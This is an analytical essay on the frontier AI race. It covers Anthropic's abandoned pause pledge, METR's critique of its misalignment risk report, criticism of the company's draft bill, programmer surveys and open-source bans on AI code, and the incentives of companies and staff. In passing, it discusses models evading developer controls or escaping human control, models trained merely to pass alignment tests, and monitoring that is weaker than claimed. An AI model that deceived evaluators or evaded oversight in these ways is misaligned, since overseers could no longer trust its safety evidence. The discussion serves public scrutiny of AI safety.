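Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough if superintelligence arrives soon. In a follow-up a year later, he suggested legal liability and, if that failed, a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a weekly approval. Because each approval would cover every chip or none, the signers couldn't favour one country, but they would also be reluctant to refuse.

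### The argument for joining the race

Defenders of companies such as Anthropic usually argue that powerful AI is coming whatever any one group does, and that a careful company at the front can study the most advanced models and set standards that others copy. They say this does more good than the company does harm by speeding up AI development.

The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway is much stronger now than when Altman made it in 2015, because companies in several countries can train advanced models. But the people who acted on the claim helped to make it true. Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google hurried to respond. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, which supports the claim, but OpenAI, which set the race off, was also founded to make AI safer. Google's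 researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, so someone would probably have built a similar chatbot eventually, though nobody knows how much later.

Amodei has a good case that safety researchers need advanced models. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That is a reason to give safety researchers access to the best models, but it doesn't show that they have to work for a company that is making the next model more capable. Researchers have also barely explored current models, which is an argument for waiting before building more advanced ones.

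The evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals is fairly strong. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have done so, and notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on the idea. Amodei also says that he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

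Bad practices spread too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and have since gradually reversed those bans. The index also gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so a good example from the leading companies has not been enough to get every company to follow it.

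The remaining question is whether the influence gained by building AI justifies speeding up its development. Suppose three careless companies are equally likely to build superhuman AI first, and whichever does has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful fourth company would have a 10% chance if it got there first.

| Invented scenario | Careless companies' risk | Careful company's risk | Overall risk |
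|---|---|---|---|
| No fourth company | 30% | – | 30% |
| It joins and changes nothing else | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| It joins and everyone hurries | 37% | 17% | 32% |
| Everyone hurries, but rivals copy its safeguards | 27% | 17% | 24.5% |

In this example, someone else gets there first three times out of four, so the newcomer's own caution isn't enough. It also has to make its rivals safer by more than it adds to the danger by hurrying them. Amodei admits that there is "a real tension here", because a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, but its lead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy works on balance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races, towards safety and towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate".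 If he is right about the standards, rivals that copy them won't become much safer.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause, which critics of the race could point to. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

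Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, dangerous abilities turned out to be hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time they finished. Second, the US government had shown little interest in AI safety. Third, some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to build. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, considers the level of security needed to keep out the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

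The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a plan of safety goals, which the company describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic must also produce a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

The problem with the third reason is that the pause was meant for exactly this case. If a company cannot build the safeguards a model needs, a promise to stop is the only part of the policy that still protects anyone. Anthropic kept that promise while the safeguards were manageable, but dropped it when they began to look impossible.

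The best defence is that if Anthropic alone paused, less careful companies would take the lead, as in the payoff table for racing. An Anthropic employee, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. The employee concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was firmer. In a discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, a commenter quotes an earlier explanation of such policies, that "if needed, we will delay" development. The commenter thinks it would be strange if this had meant a delay only when everyone else delays too.

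So Anthropic probably did not break its own rules, but it lost some trust. That matters more for Anthropic than for most companies, because the Race to the Top depends on recruits, customers and rivals believing its commitments. Heidy Khlaaf is less forgiving in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She thinks the company always focused too much on future catastrophes, neglected harm from current AI, and is now dropping a "veneer of safety".

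### METR's review

The risk reports gave outsiders claims to check. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic set out a chain of claims to show that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. For example, it claimed that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

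METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the models of July was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

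This is a worrying way to pass, since a model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe with each improvement, and Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The review was also fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, so a longer investigation might have found stronger or weaker evidence for Anthropic's claims.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting people read the review. The company could have vetoed it or cut parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic has responded to criticism before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on automated research, found its argument inadequate, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR had far more access for its November review. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any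 removals and whether they affected its findings.

Better access will not solve the whole problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. If training has only taught a model to pass alignment tests, an honest company and an expert reviewer could both wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

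### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The nonprofit had also organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It also objects to Anthropic's lobbying.

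The signers include Nate Soares, who wants AI development stopped, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers because its questions seemed too alarmist. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes the nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, who said the signers all saw a threat in a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". They share a distrust of Anthropic, but their aims are so different that they would not agree on what it should do instead.

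"Weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published a long explanation the day it made the change. The charge of racing is harder to settle. Amodei says the Race to the Top is about setting an example, not about beating careless companies to powerful AI, and he has called for a slowdown. But the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses the company of a "reckless attempt" to build self-improving AI. According to Constantin, it also complains that Anthropic presents this to investors as a core advantage.

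Anthropic's rivals are in the same race and mostly promise less, so singling out Anthropic for criticism could teach them not to make any promises. But promises affect behaviour only if someone complains when a company drops them. The fairest verdict is probably Mowshowitz's (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

Karpf (2026) concludes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even if Amodei's concern is sincere, the company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and wants states to be free to go further.

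### A delay and a speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident forced the delay. Six weeks is a real sacrifice when the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic no longer promises to make this kind of pause, so the delay is some evidence that the company's caution does not depend entirely on the old policy.

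Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The wait is an early, experimental version of a legal limit on the speed of self-improvement. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

A fixed wait matters more as AI research gets faster. Suppose a company uses each model to build the next, and building one takes 90 days. It can produce about four models a year without a wait, 3.5 with Anthropic's 14-day wait and two with a 90-day wait. If AI cuts the building time to 10 days, the company could produce 36 models a year without a wait, 15 with the 14-day wait and still fewer than four with the 90-day wait. So a 14-day wait would do little today and would still allow a very fast takeoff later, while a 90-day wait would firmly limit the takeoff's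 speed. But neither wait would stop progress completely, because researchers could keep working with the previous model until they got permission to use the new one.

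## How are working programmers responding?

Most working programmers have no say in how fast frontier AI develops, but many use it every day. In 2026 surveys, more programmers liked AI tools than disliked them. They worry mainly about workload, jobs and the quality of their code. A few well-known open-source projects have banned AI-written contributions.

### Is the workforce splitting in two?

Segal and Rachitsky (2026), in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, describe two workforces, one half amplified by AI and the other half shaken by it. Their survey covered designers, researchers and founders as well as programmers. They asked how working with AI had changed people's view of themselves as professionals:

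| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Amplified (I can do more, and better) | 49.0% |
| Redefined (my role is changing, neither clearly for better nor for worse) | 27.4% |
| Destabilized (I'm less sure where I stand) | 13.9% |
| Diminished (I feel less essential or valuable) | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | 3.2% |

About half of the programmers feel amplified, while only 19% feel destabilized or diminished. The negative group reaches half only if it includes people who said the change was neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

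Answers to this question predicted career optimism better than role, seniority and company size combined. Amplified people were about 1.55 standard deviations more optimistic than diminished people. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen amplified person would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen diminished one about 86% of the time. This gap is large, but it compares the happiest group with the unhappiest 5%.

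Why someone falls into one group or the other is less clear. Designers and researchers reported the most anxiety about AI, and founders were the happiest overall. But Segal and Rachitsky also found that the quality of a person's manager was the strongest influence on burnout, and someone exhausted by a bad manager might feel diminished and pessimistic regardless of how AI has changed their job.

They published the survey in Rachitsky's newsletter, which offers some subscribers a free year of AI tools such as Cursor, a code editor. The newsletter's readers are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most tech workers, so if many respondents were readers, the survey may overstate the amplified share.

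Only 22% worried about losing their job to AI, though about 40% worried about losing it for any reason. More feared doing more work for the same pay (51%) or getting trapped at an unsustainable pace (46%), and 41% feared the quality of their work would fall. Since 82% said AI made them more productive, many seem to expect their employers to keep most of the benefit. The share reporting significant burnout rose from 45% to 56% in a year.

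### How far do programmers trust the tools?

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a much larger survey. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, though fewer than half of the respondents answered the main questions about AI.

Our World in Data cautions that the respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

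Of those who answered, 62% viewed AI tools at work favourably and 22% unfavourably. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) adds that 83% used at least one AI tool. The question about trust had several possible answers:

| How far respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
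| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four rows and reports that 87% have some trust in AI, up from 31% in 2025. The comparison is misleading because the 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI's output, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and a programmer who trusts code only after checking it might well have answered no. The first two rows alone add up to 23%. The table mostly shows that programmers think AI's work needs checking.

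Opinions are less favourable when the question is about AI in general. Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,463 developers between July and September, found that about half were positive and roughly 40% were negative. More than a third of respondents chose neutral, slightly positive or slightly negative, and fewer than one in ten chose either extreme, although the report describes these views as "heavily polarised".

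### Adopting AI fully

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, belongs to Anthropic, and its developers use AI heavily. They also maintain their own version of Zig, the programming language they write Bun in. Willison (2026) reports that they changed that version to make Bun compile four times as fast, but don't plan to offer the change to Zig's maintainers, who ban AI-written contributions. A Zig contributor replied that the team would have refused the change anyway, because it affects the design of the language.

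Other projects welcome AI-written code from strangers. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found 118 with rules on AI. Of these, 60 welcomed AI's help and another 32 permitted it. The database project ClickHouse doesn't ask contributors to disclose their use of AI, which it compares to using a keyboard. But 88 of the 118 required a person to take part, usually by checking and understanding the code before submitting it.

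Some programmers may be using AI to work for themselves. The share of Stack Overflow's survey respondents who work alone rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year, and the company suggests that AI agents are making this easier. But the increase could just as easily come from people who started working alone because they lost a job.

### Refusing AI-written code

Hora and Robbes found 26 projects that discouraged AI-written contributions, fewer than 3% of the 1,000 they examined. Their reasons fall into a few groups:

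- **Legal.** Many projects ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. A model may reproduce code from its training data without revealing the source, so a contributor can't always be sure. QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, declines AI-generated code under its rules on where code comes from.
- **Workload.** The photo manager immich objects that AI-written changes take too much back-and-forth. CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes maintainers who received 20 proposed changes in 15 minutes.
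- **Quality and principle.** The file-sharing program copyparty advertises itself as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software".

RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* covers 86 organisations and concludes that most policies put code quality and reviewers' time ahead of copyright. That is one analyst's reading, but it fits some bans that would otherwise be puzzling. For example, Open Source Says No, a website that catalogues bans, lists a directory of add-ons for Claude. The directory's maintainers stopped taking AI-assisted submissions because they were getting too many.

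An example with invented numbers shows how more submissions can leave a project worse off. Suppose maintainers have time to review 20 changes a week, and 20 arrive, of which 10 are good. Then AI raises the number of submissions to 60, of which 15 are good. If the maintainers pick 20 at random, they will find only five good ones on average, half as many as before, although people are submitting more good work. A successful ban on AI submissions would bring back the original 10, but with a reliable way to sort the submissions, the maintainers could find up to 15.

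*Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), by Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, gives a less obvious reason for the ban. Helping a newcomer often takes maintainers more effort than writing the change themselves, but they do it because some newcomers become trusted experts who contribute for years. A contributor who merely passes a reviewer's questions to a chatbot is unlikely to become one.

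Cro accepts that someone could use AI well, but thinks there are plenty of other people to invest in. This argument is a good one for a project that has more volunteers than it can train. It will weaken if nearly all skilled programmers come to use AI, because a ban would then exclude most of the experts Zig hopes to develop.

Debian, a volunteer-built operating system on which Ubuntu is based, considered banning AI-assisted contributions but decided to allow them. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) includes the proposed ban. In August, developers ranked nine options, and the winner had to beat each of the others head to head. Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* (2026) reports that "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won, beating "Debian is created by humans" by 251 votes to 139. Contributors may use AI without disclosing it, but they remain responsible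 for what they submit.

The vote doesn't show that Debian's developers like AI. Raphaël Hertzog, one of the voters, writes in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM* (2026) that he would make AI disappear if he could. He objects to its harm to the environment and to how companies gather training data. But he also wanted to avoid dividing Debian or putting off newcomers with a rule that might be hard to defend later.

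Other communities have been stricter. Members of Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, voted in July to stop hosting software that is mostly AI-generated, as Sneddon (2026) reports in *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*. In October, moderators of the Reddit forum r/opensource barred AI projects. Zorz (2026) writes in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that the new rules also kept out people who maintain a project alone and people who don't speak English.

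GitHub now lets maintainers restrict contributions to approved collaborators. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that such limits reduce the number of poor submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. In the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks, the malicious software came from accounts that projects already trusted.

### Running models at home

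Some programmers want AI's help without depending on an AI company. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents who use coding agents use Anthropic's Claude Code and 59% use GitHub Copilot. A price rise or service interruption at either company would therefore affect many of them.

Programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama let programmers run a downloaded model on their own computers. Ardan Labs, which trains programmers, offers Kronk, an open-source tool for using local models in software written in the Go language.

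Confidentiality is another reason to run models locally. Debian's new policy forbids contributors from sending private messages, passwords or unpublished security flaws to outside AI services without clear permission. But local models don't satisfy projects that object to AI-written code itself. QEMU's ban lists Meta's downloadable Llama models alongside ChatGPT and Claude, because the legal doubt is the same wherever the model runs.

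### Is AI taking their jobs?

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. It estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the trend, though few laid-off designers are likely to move into construction.

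The count depends on what companies choose to disclose, so the true number could be higher or lower. Some executives may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, because automation sounds better to investors, while others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US say the shortfall in white-collar jobs comes from employers hiring fewer people, which layoff counts don't include, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The drop in hiring could be especially hard on new graduates, who need a first job to get the experience employers want.

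AI is a plausible cause of the recent part of this decline, but it doesn't explain the beginning well. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old, and few companies could have replaced many workers with it. Interest rates had risen steeply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued. Better evidence would come from comparing similar jobs that differ mainly in how much of the work AI can do.

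Students are turning away from computer science. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% this autumn, while undergraduate enrolment overall rose slightly. The two-year fall was 18%, so the decline has sped up from about 7% in the first year. Graduate enrolment fell 27% over the same two years, but graduate programmes rely heavily on foreign students, so visa rules may explain part of that.

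These figures show what students expect, and their expectations may come from headlines like that one. If students are too pessimistic, employers could be short of programmers in a few years.

Some developers are uneasy about their careers. In the Devographics survey, nearly one in ten had been laid off within the previous nine months, and 26% thought they would probably have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Those reasons could include AI, but also a weak economy or poor health.

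### Does daily use make people less alarmed?

Programmers who use AI daily are more positive about it than those who don't. Stack Overflow found that 71% of daily users were favourable, compared with 62% of all respondents. The second figure includes the daily users, so the gap between them and everyone else is more than nine points. If daily users made up 60% of the sample, just under half of the others would be favourable.

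But people who like a tool tend to use it more, and people who dislike it may give it up. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares the 2025 survey with a separate survey from April 2026. The share of respondents using AI agents daily rose from 14% to 37%, and the share using no AI rose from 14% to 21%. Some programmers may have tried AI and rejected it, though the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people.

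More than 70% of respondents to Stack Overflow's surveys viewed AI tools favourably in 2023 and 2024, but only 60% did in 2025, when more of them were using the tools. Using AI may have put some people off, but the drop doesn't prove it. Enthusiasts usually adopt a tool first, so the average user becomes less enthusiastic as more reluctant people start using it, even if nobody changes their mind. Only a survey that followed the same people for several years could separate these explanations.

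Liking a coding tool is also weak evidence of whether a programmer fears catastrophe. Alex Cloud of Anthropic has handed all coding to Claude, yet signed the July letter asking for the means to slow AI down. A programmer who thinks AI is too unreliable to threaten humanity can still lose their job if a manager thinks it is reliable enough to replace them.

The two fears also call for different remedies. A pause in frontier development might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but employers could keep automating work with the models they already have. If Amodei is right that companies have barely begun to exploit existing AI, programmers' jobs could keep changing for years after a pause began.

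## Do money, careers and community explain who takes which side?

Money explains the positions of companies better than the opinions of their staff. Nvidia and the cloud companies signed a letter defending open models, which bring them customers, but OpenAI and Google signed it too, even though they mainly sell access to closed models. Hundreds of employees have asked for limits on the companies that pay them, and one researcher left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares. Communities also matter, but it is hard to tell whether a community changes its members' minds or attracts people who already agree with it.

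### What each company sells

A company's financial interest explains its position only if someone could have predicted the position from it. Under a simple rule, companies that profit from the use of open models would defend them, and companies that sell closed models would want open ones restricted.

| Company | How it makes money from AI | Prediction | Open Weights letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips, which open models also need | Support | Signed |
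| Microsoft | Rents out computers that run many developers' models | Support | Signed |
| Google | Sells access to its closed Gemini models and rents out computers | Unclear | Signed |
| OpenAI | Sells access to closed models | Opposition | Signed |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Opposition | Did not sign |

The rule also fits many of the other signatories. PPC Land lists Dell, which sells servers; DoorDash and Box, which buy AI and want it to be cheap; and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, whose startups often build on other people's models. The rule doesn't explain Mozilla or the Linux Foundation, nonprofits that promoted open software long before today's language models existed.

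Self-interest fails most clearly to explain why OpenAI signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that Anthropic was left defending a business model on which OpenAI and Google also depend. Self-interest can explain the signature in hindsight, since OpenAI had released an open-weight model of its own, the letter committed it to nothing, and refusing to sign would have annoyed developers. But if goodwill counts as an interest, self-interest could have explained a refusal just as easily, so it didn't predict either choice.

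Predictions about who will support a slowdown are even less reliable. A pact that held every company to the same pace would tend to preserve the current ranking, so the leaders should favor it and those behind them should object. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been more open to the idea than Meta. Nvidia sells more chips when companies race, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a coordinated slowdown. But Elon Musk, whose company xAI is not in the lead, wrote that Dario Amodei was right, and the chief scientist of Meta AI signed the employees' letter.

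### What Anthropic has at stake

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 shows how much money is involved. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue would take about 13 years to match those commitments, so the company is counting on very fast growth.

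Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October version of the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company accepts embedded evaluators but will take part in the rest of its slowdown plan only if the whole industry does. This is the position one would expect from financial interest, since a company with these commitments would suffer badly if it slowed down alone. An industry-wide slowdown would hurt it less, because it could use the computers it has ordered to serve customers.

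The filing also tests a common suspicion about AI companies. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) mentions sceptics who think the companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. If alarm were mainly a sales pitch, a document written for investors would be a natural place for it. Yet Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. This counts against the sales-pitch theory, at least for investors. It also leaves Anthropic open to the complaint that it warns the public more plainly than it warns investors.

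Outside shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic race its competitors. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. On other shareholder votes, a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote, however much of the company they own. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So the founders can't easily blame investors for their decisions, although Anthropic still has to pay for its computers no matter who controls it.

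### The draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

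Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to report it. A company could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again next year would still have a reason to be lenient.

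The word "imminent" may matter more than either number. Anthropic has admitted that its tests of biological knowledge can no longer determine how high the risk is. Under the draft bill, that kind of uncertainty would favour release, because the government would have to prove the danger to a court using the same inconclusive tests.

Anthropic's draft AI bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He argues that the draft might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests seem to have outweighed its concern for safety.

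Anthropic replied that the bill contained "sensible policies" it had been recommending to lawmakers since June. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Anthropic may reasonably want a high threshold because it fears a government that can block a model for political reasons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and in June export controls took two of its models offline. But protection from arbitrary officials doesn't require such a demanding definition of danger, and Anthropic sells the models that the definition would protect. The draft is some of the best evidence that commercial interest shapes Anthropic's policies. It doesn't show that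 the company wants no regulation at all, since Anthropic could have asked for no new laws, as Huang does.

### Does alarm protect large companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, made a charge of this kind in July when he wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", as PPC Land reports.

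Amodei denied wanting a ban on open models and added that barring American companies from using Chinese models would shield US developers from competition, which he said had never been his company's goal. PPC Land also relays an unnamed source's claim that leading labs or their allies propose a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. The source doesn't name a lab, so the claim doesn't contradict Amodei, but it makes Sacks's suspicion about the industry harder to dismiss.

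The measures that Amodei does support would still help Anthropic. Chip controls would hold back Moonshot. Government action against distillation would spare Anthropic the frustrating work of finding the accounts responsible, which it can often identify only after they have copied a great deal. These benefits are good reasons to check his arguments carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

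The usual worry about regulatory capture is that safety rules cost small companies proportionally more. If mandatory testing cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of revenue for a company earning $68 billion, Anthropic's current rate, but 40% for a startup earning $50 million. A rule that applied to both would protect the larger company even if everyone who wrote it was sincere.

Anthropic's proposals mostly avoid burdening smaller developers. Its 2025 plan for transparency rules targeted developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research and capital spending. Amodei's testing plan would exempt less capable models built by startups and universities. A more plausible worry is that the largest companies would help decide which abilities count as dangerous and which tests are good enough, and that later competitors would have to meet standards built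 around the first companies' products.

Sacks and Hashim accuse Anthropic of nearly opposite things. Sacks expects rules that are too harsh on its rivals, and Hashim sees rules that are too gentle on the company itself. A selfish company might want both, but it probably would not have refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That refusal led to the blacklisting and a lawsuit, so even if it won Anthropic some admiration from recruits and customers, it was an expensive way to get it.

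Scott (2026) makes a broader charge in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, published in the left-wing outlet Truthout. He thinks the two July letters, which seem to ask for opposite things, point towards the same two-tier future, with AI everywhere and a small group at the top. The Open Weights letter would make AI easier to embed throughout the economy and public life. *Pacing the Frontier* would have governments manage the most advanced models, and could make the few companies that build them indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules.

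Neither letter asks anyone to break up the AI companies or put them under public ownership, so Scott has a point about what they leave out. His prediction about rules is less certain. Any regulator of frontier AI will need technical knowledge that these companies have, and the danger of capture depends on whether the regulator can also get that knowledge elsewhere. The employees' letter leaves the design of the regulatory system open. A system run by public inspectors with their own experts would give the companies much less influence than one staffed by people on loan from Anthropic and OpenAI.

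Capture also can't explain the views of the most alarmed people. Nate Soares wants frontier development stopped, which would destroy the business of every company that supposedly benefits from his warnings.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Employees have interests too, often different from their employers'. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes them put off leaving and often leads them to complain instead.

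Hirschman thought a believable threat to leave could make complaints more effective, because managers don't want to lose good people. But he also saw that an organisation can suffer when leaving is easy, because the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first, and then nobody remains to complain about it.

AI researchers have used voice, by speaking up in meetings and signing public letters, and exit, by resigning or starting competitors. These two forms of exit have very different effects on the AI race.

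### Speaking up inside

Outsiders seldom learn what employees say in meetings. In October, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a survey of AI workers by a firm called Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82% said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because raising it felt professionally risky. That wording is much broader than the headline, which mentions only safety. Someone who let a colleague exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy would count, even if nobody was in danger.

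The figure also includes anyone who had *ever* done this. An employee who has one concern a month and raises nine out of ten would have an 85% chance of staying silent at least once within a year and a half, even though many people would call that employee outspoken. The share who had kept quiet more than once was 54%.

The sample size, the sponsor and how the agency found its respondents are unclear, so 82% is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI workers who hide safety concerns. When asked why they had kept quiet, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares. Those fears are plausible, however common they really are, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that employees receive only after working there for a certain period.

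### Signing in public

A public letter is a more visible way to raise concerns, and signing one has probably become safer. In "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published in June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to retaliate against people who reveal risks after other methods have failed. About half of the signers were anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Two years later, only about a quarter of the first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* hid their names.

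Some of that difference comes from what the letters asked for. The 2024 signers accused AI companies of having "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", while the 2026 signers made a request that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

Narrow financial interest still doesn't easily explain why employees signed the letter. Those who own shares generally gain when investors expect fast growth, and a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. A pact might protect the leading companies' position, but that doesn't explain Meta's signers very well, because Meta isn't leading. Some signers could have known the letter was unlikely to change anything, but that would imply that signing had little to do with money either way.

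### Leaving

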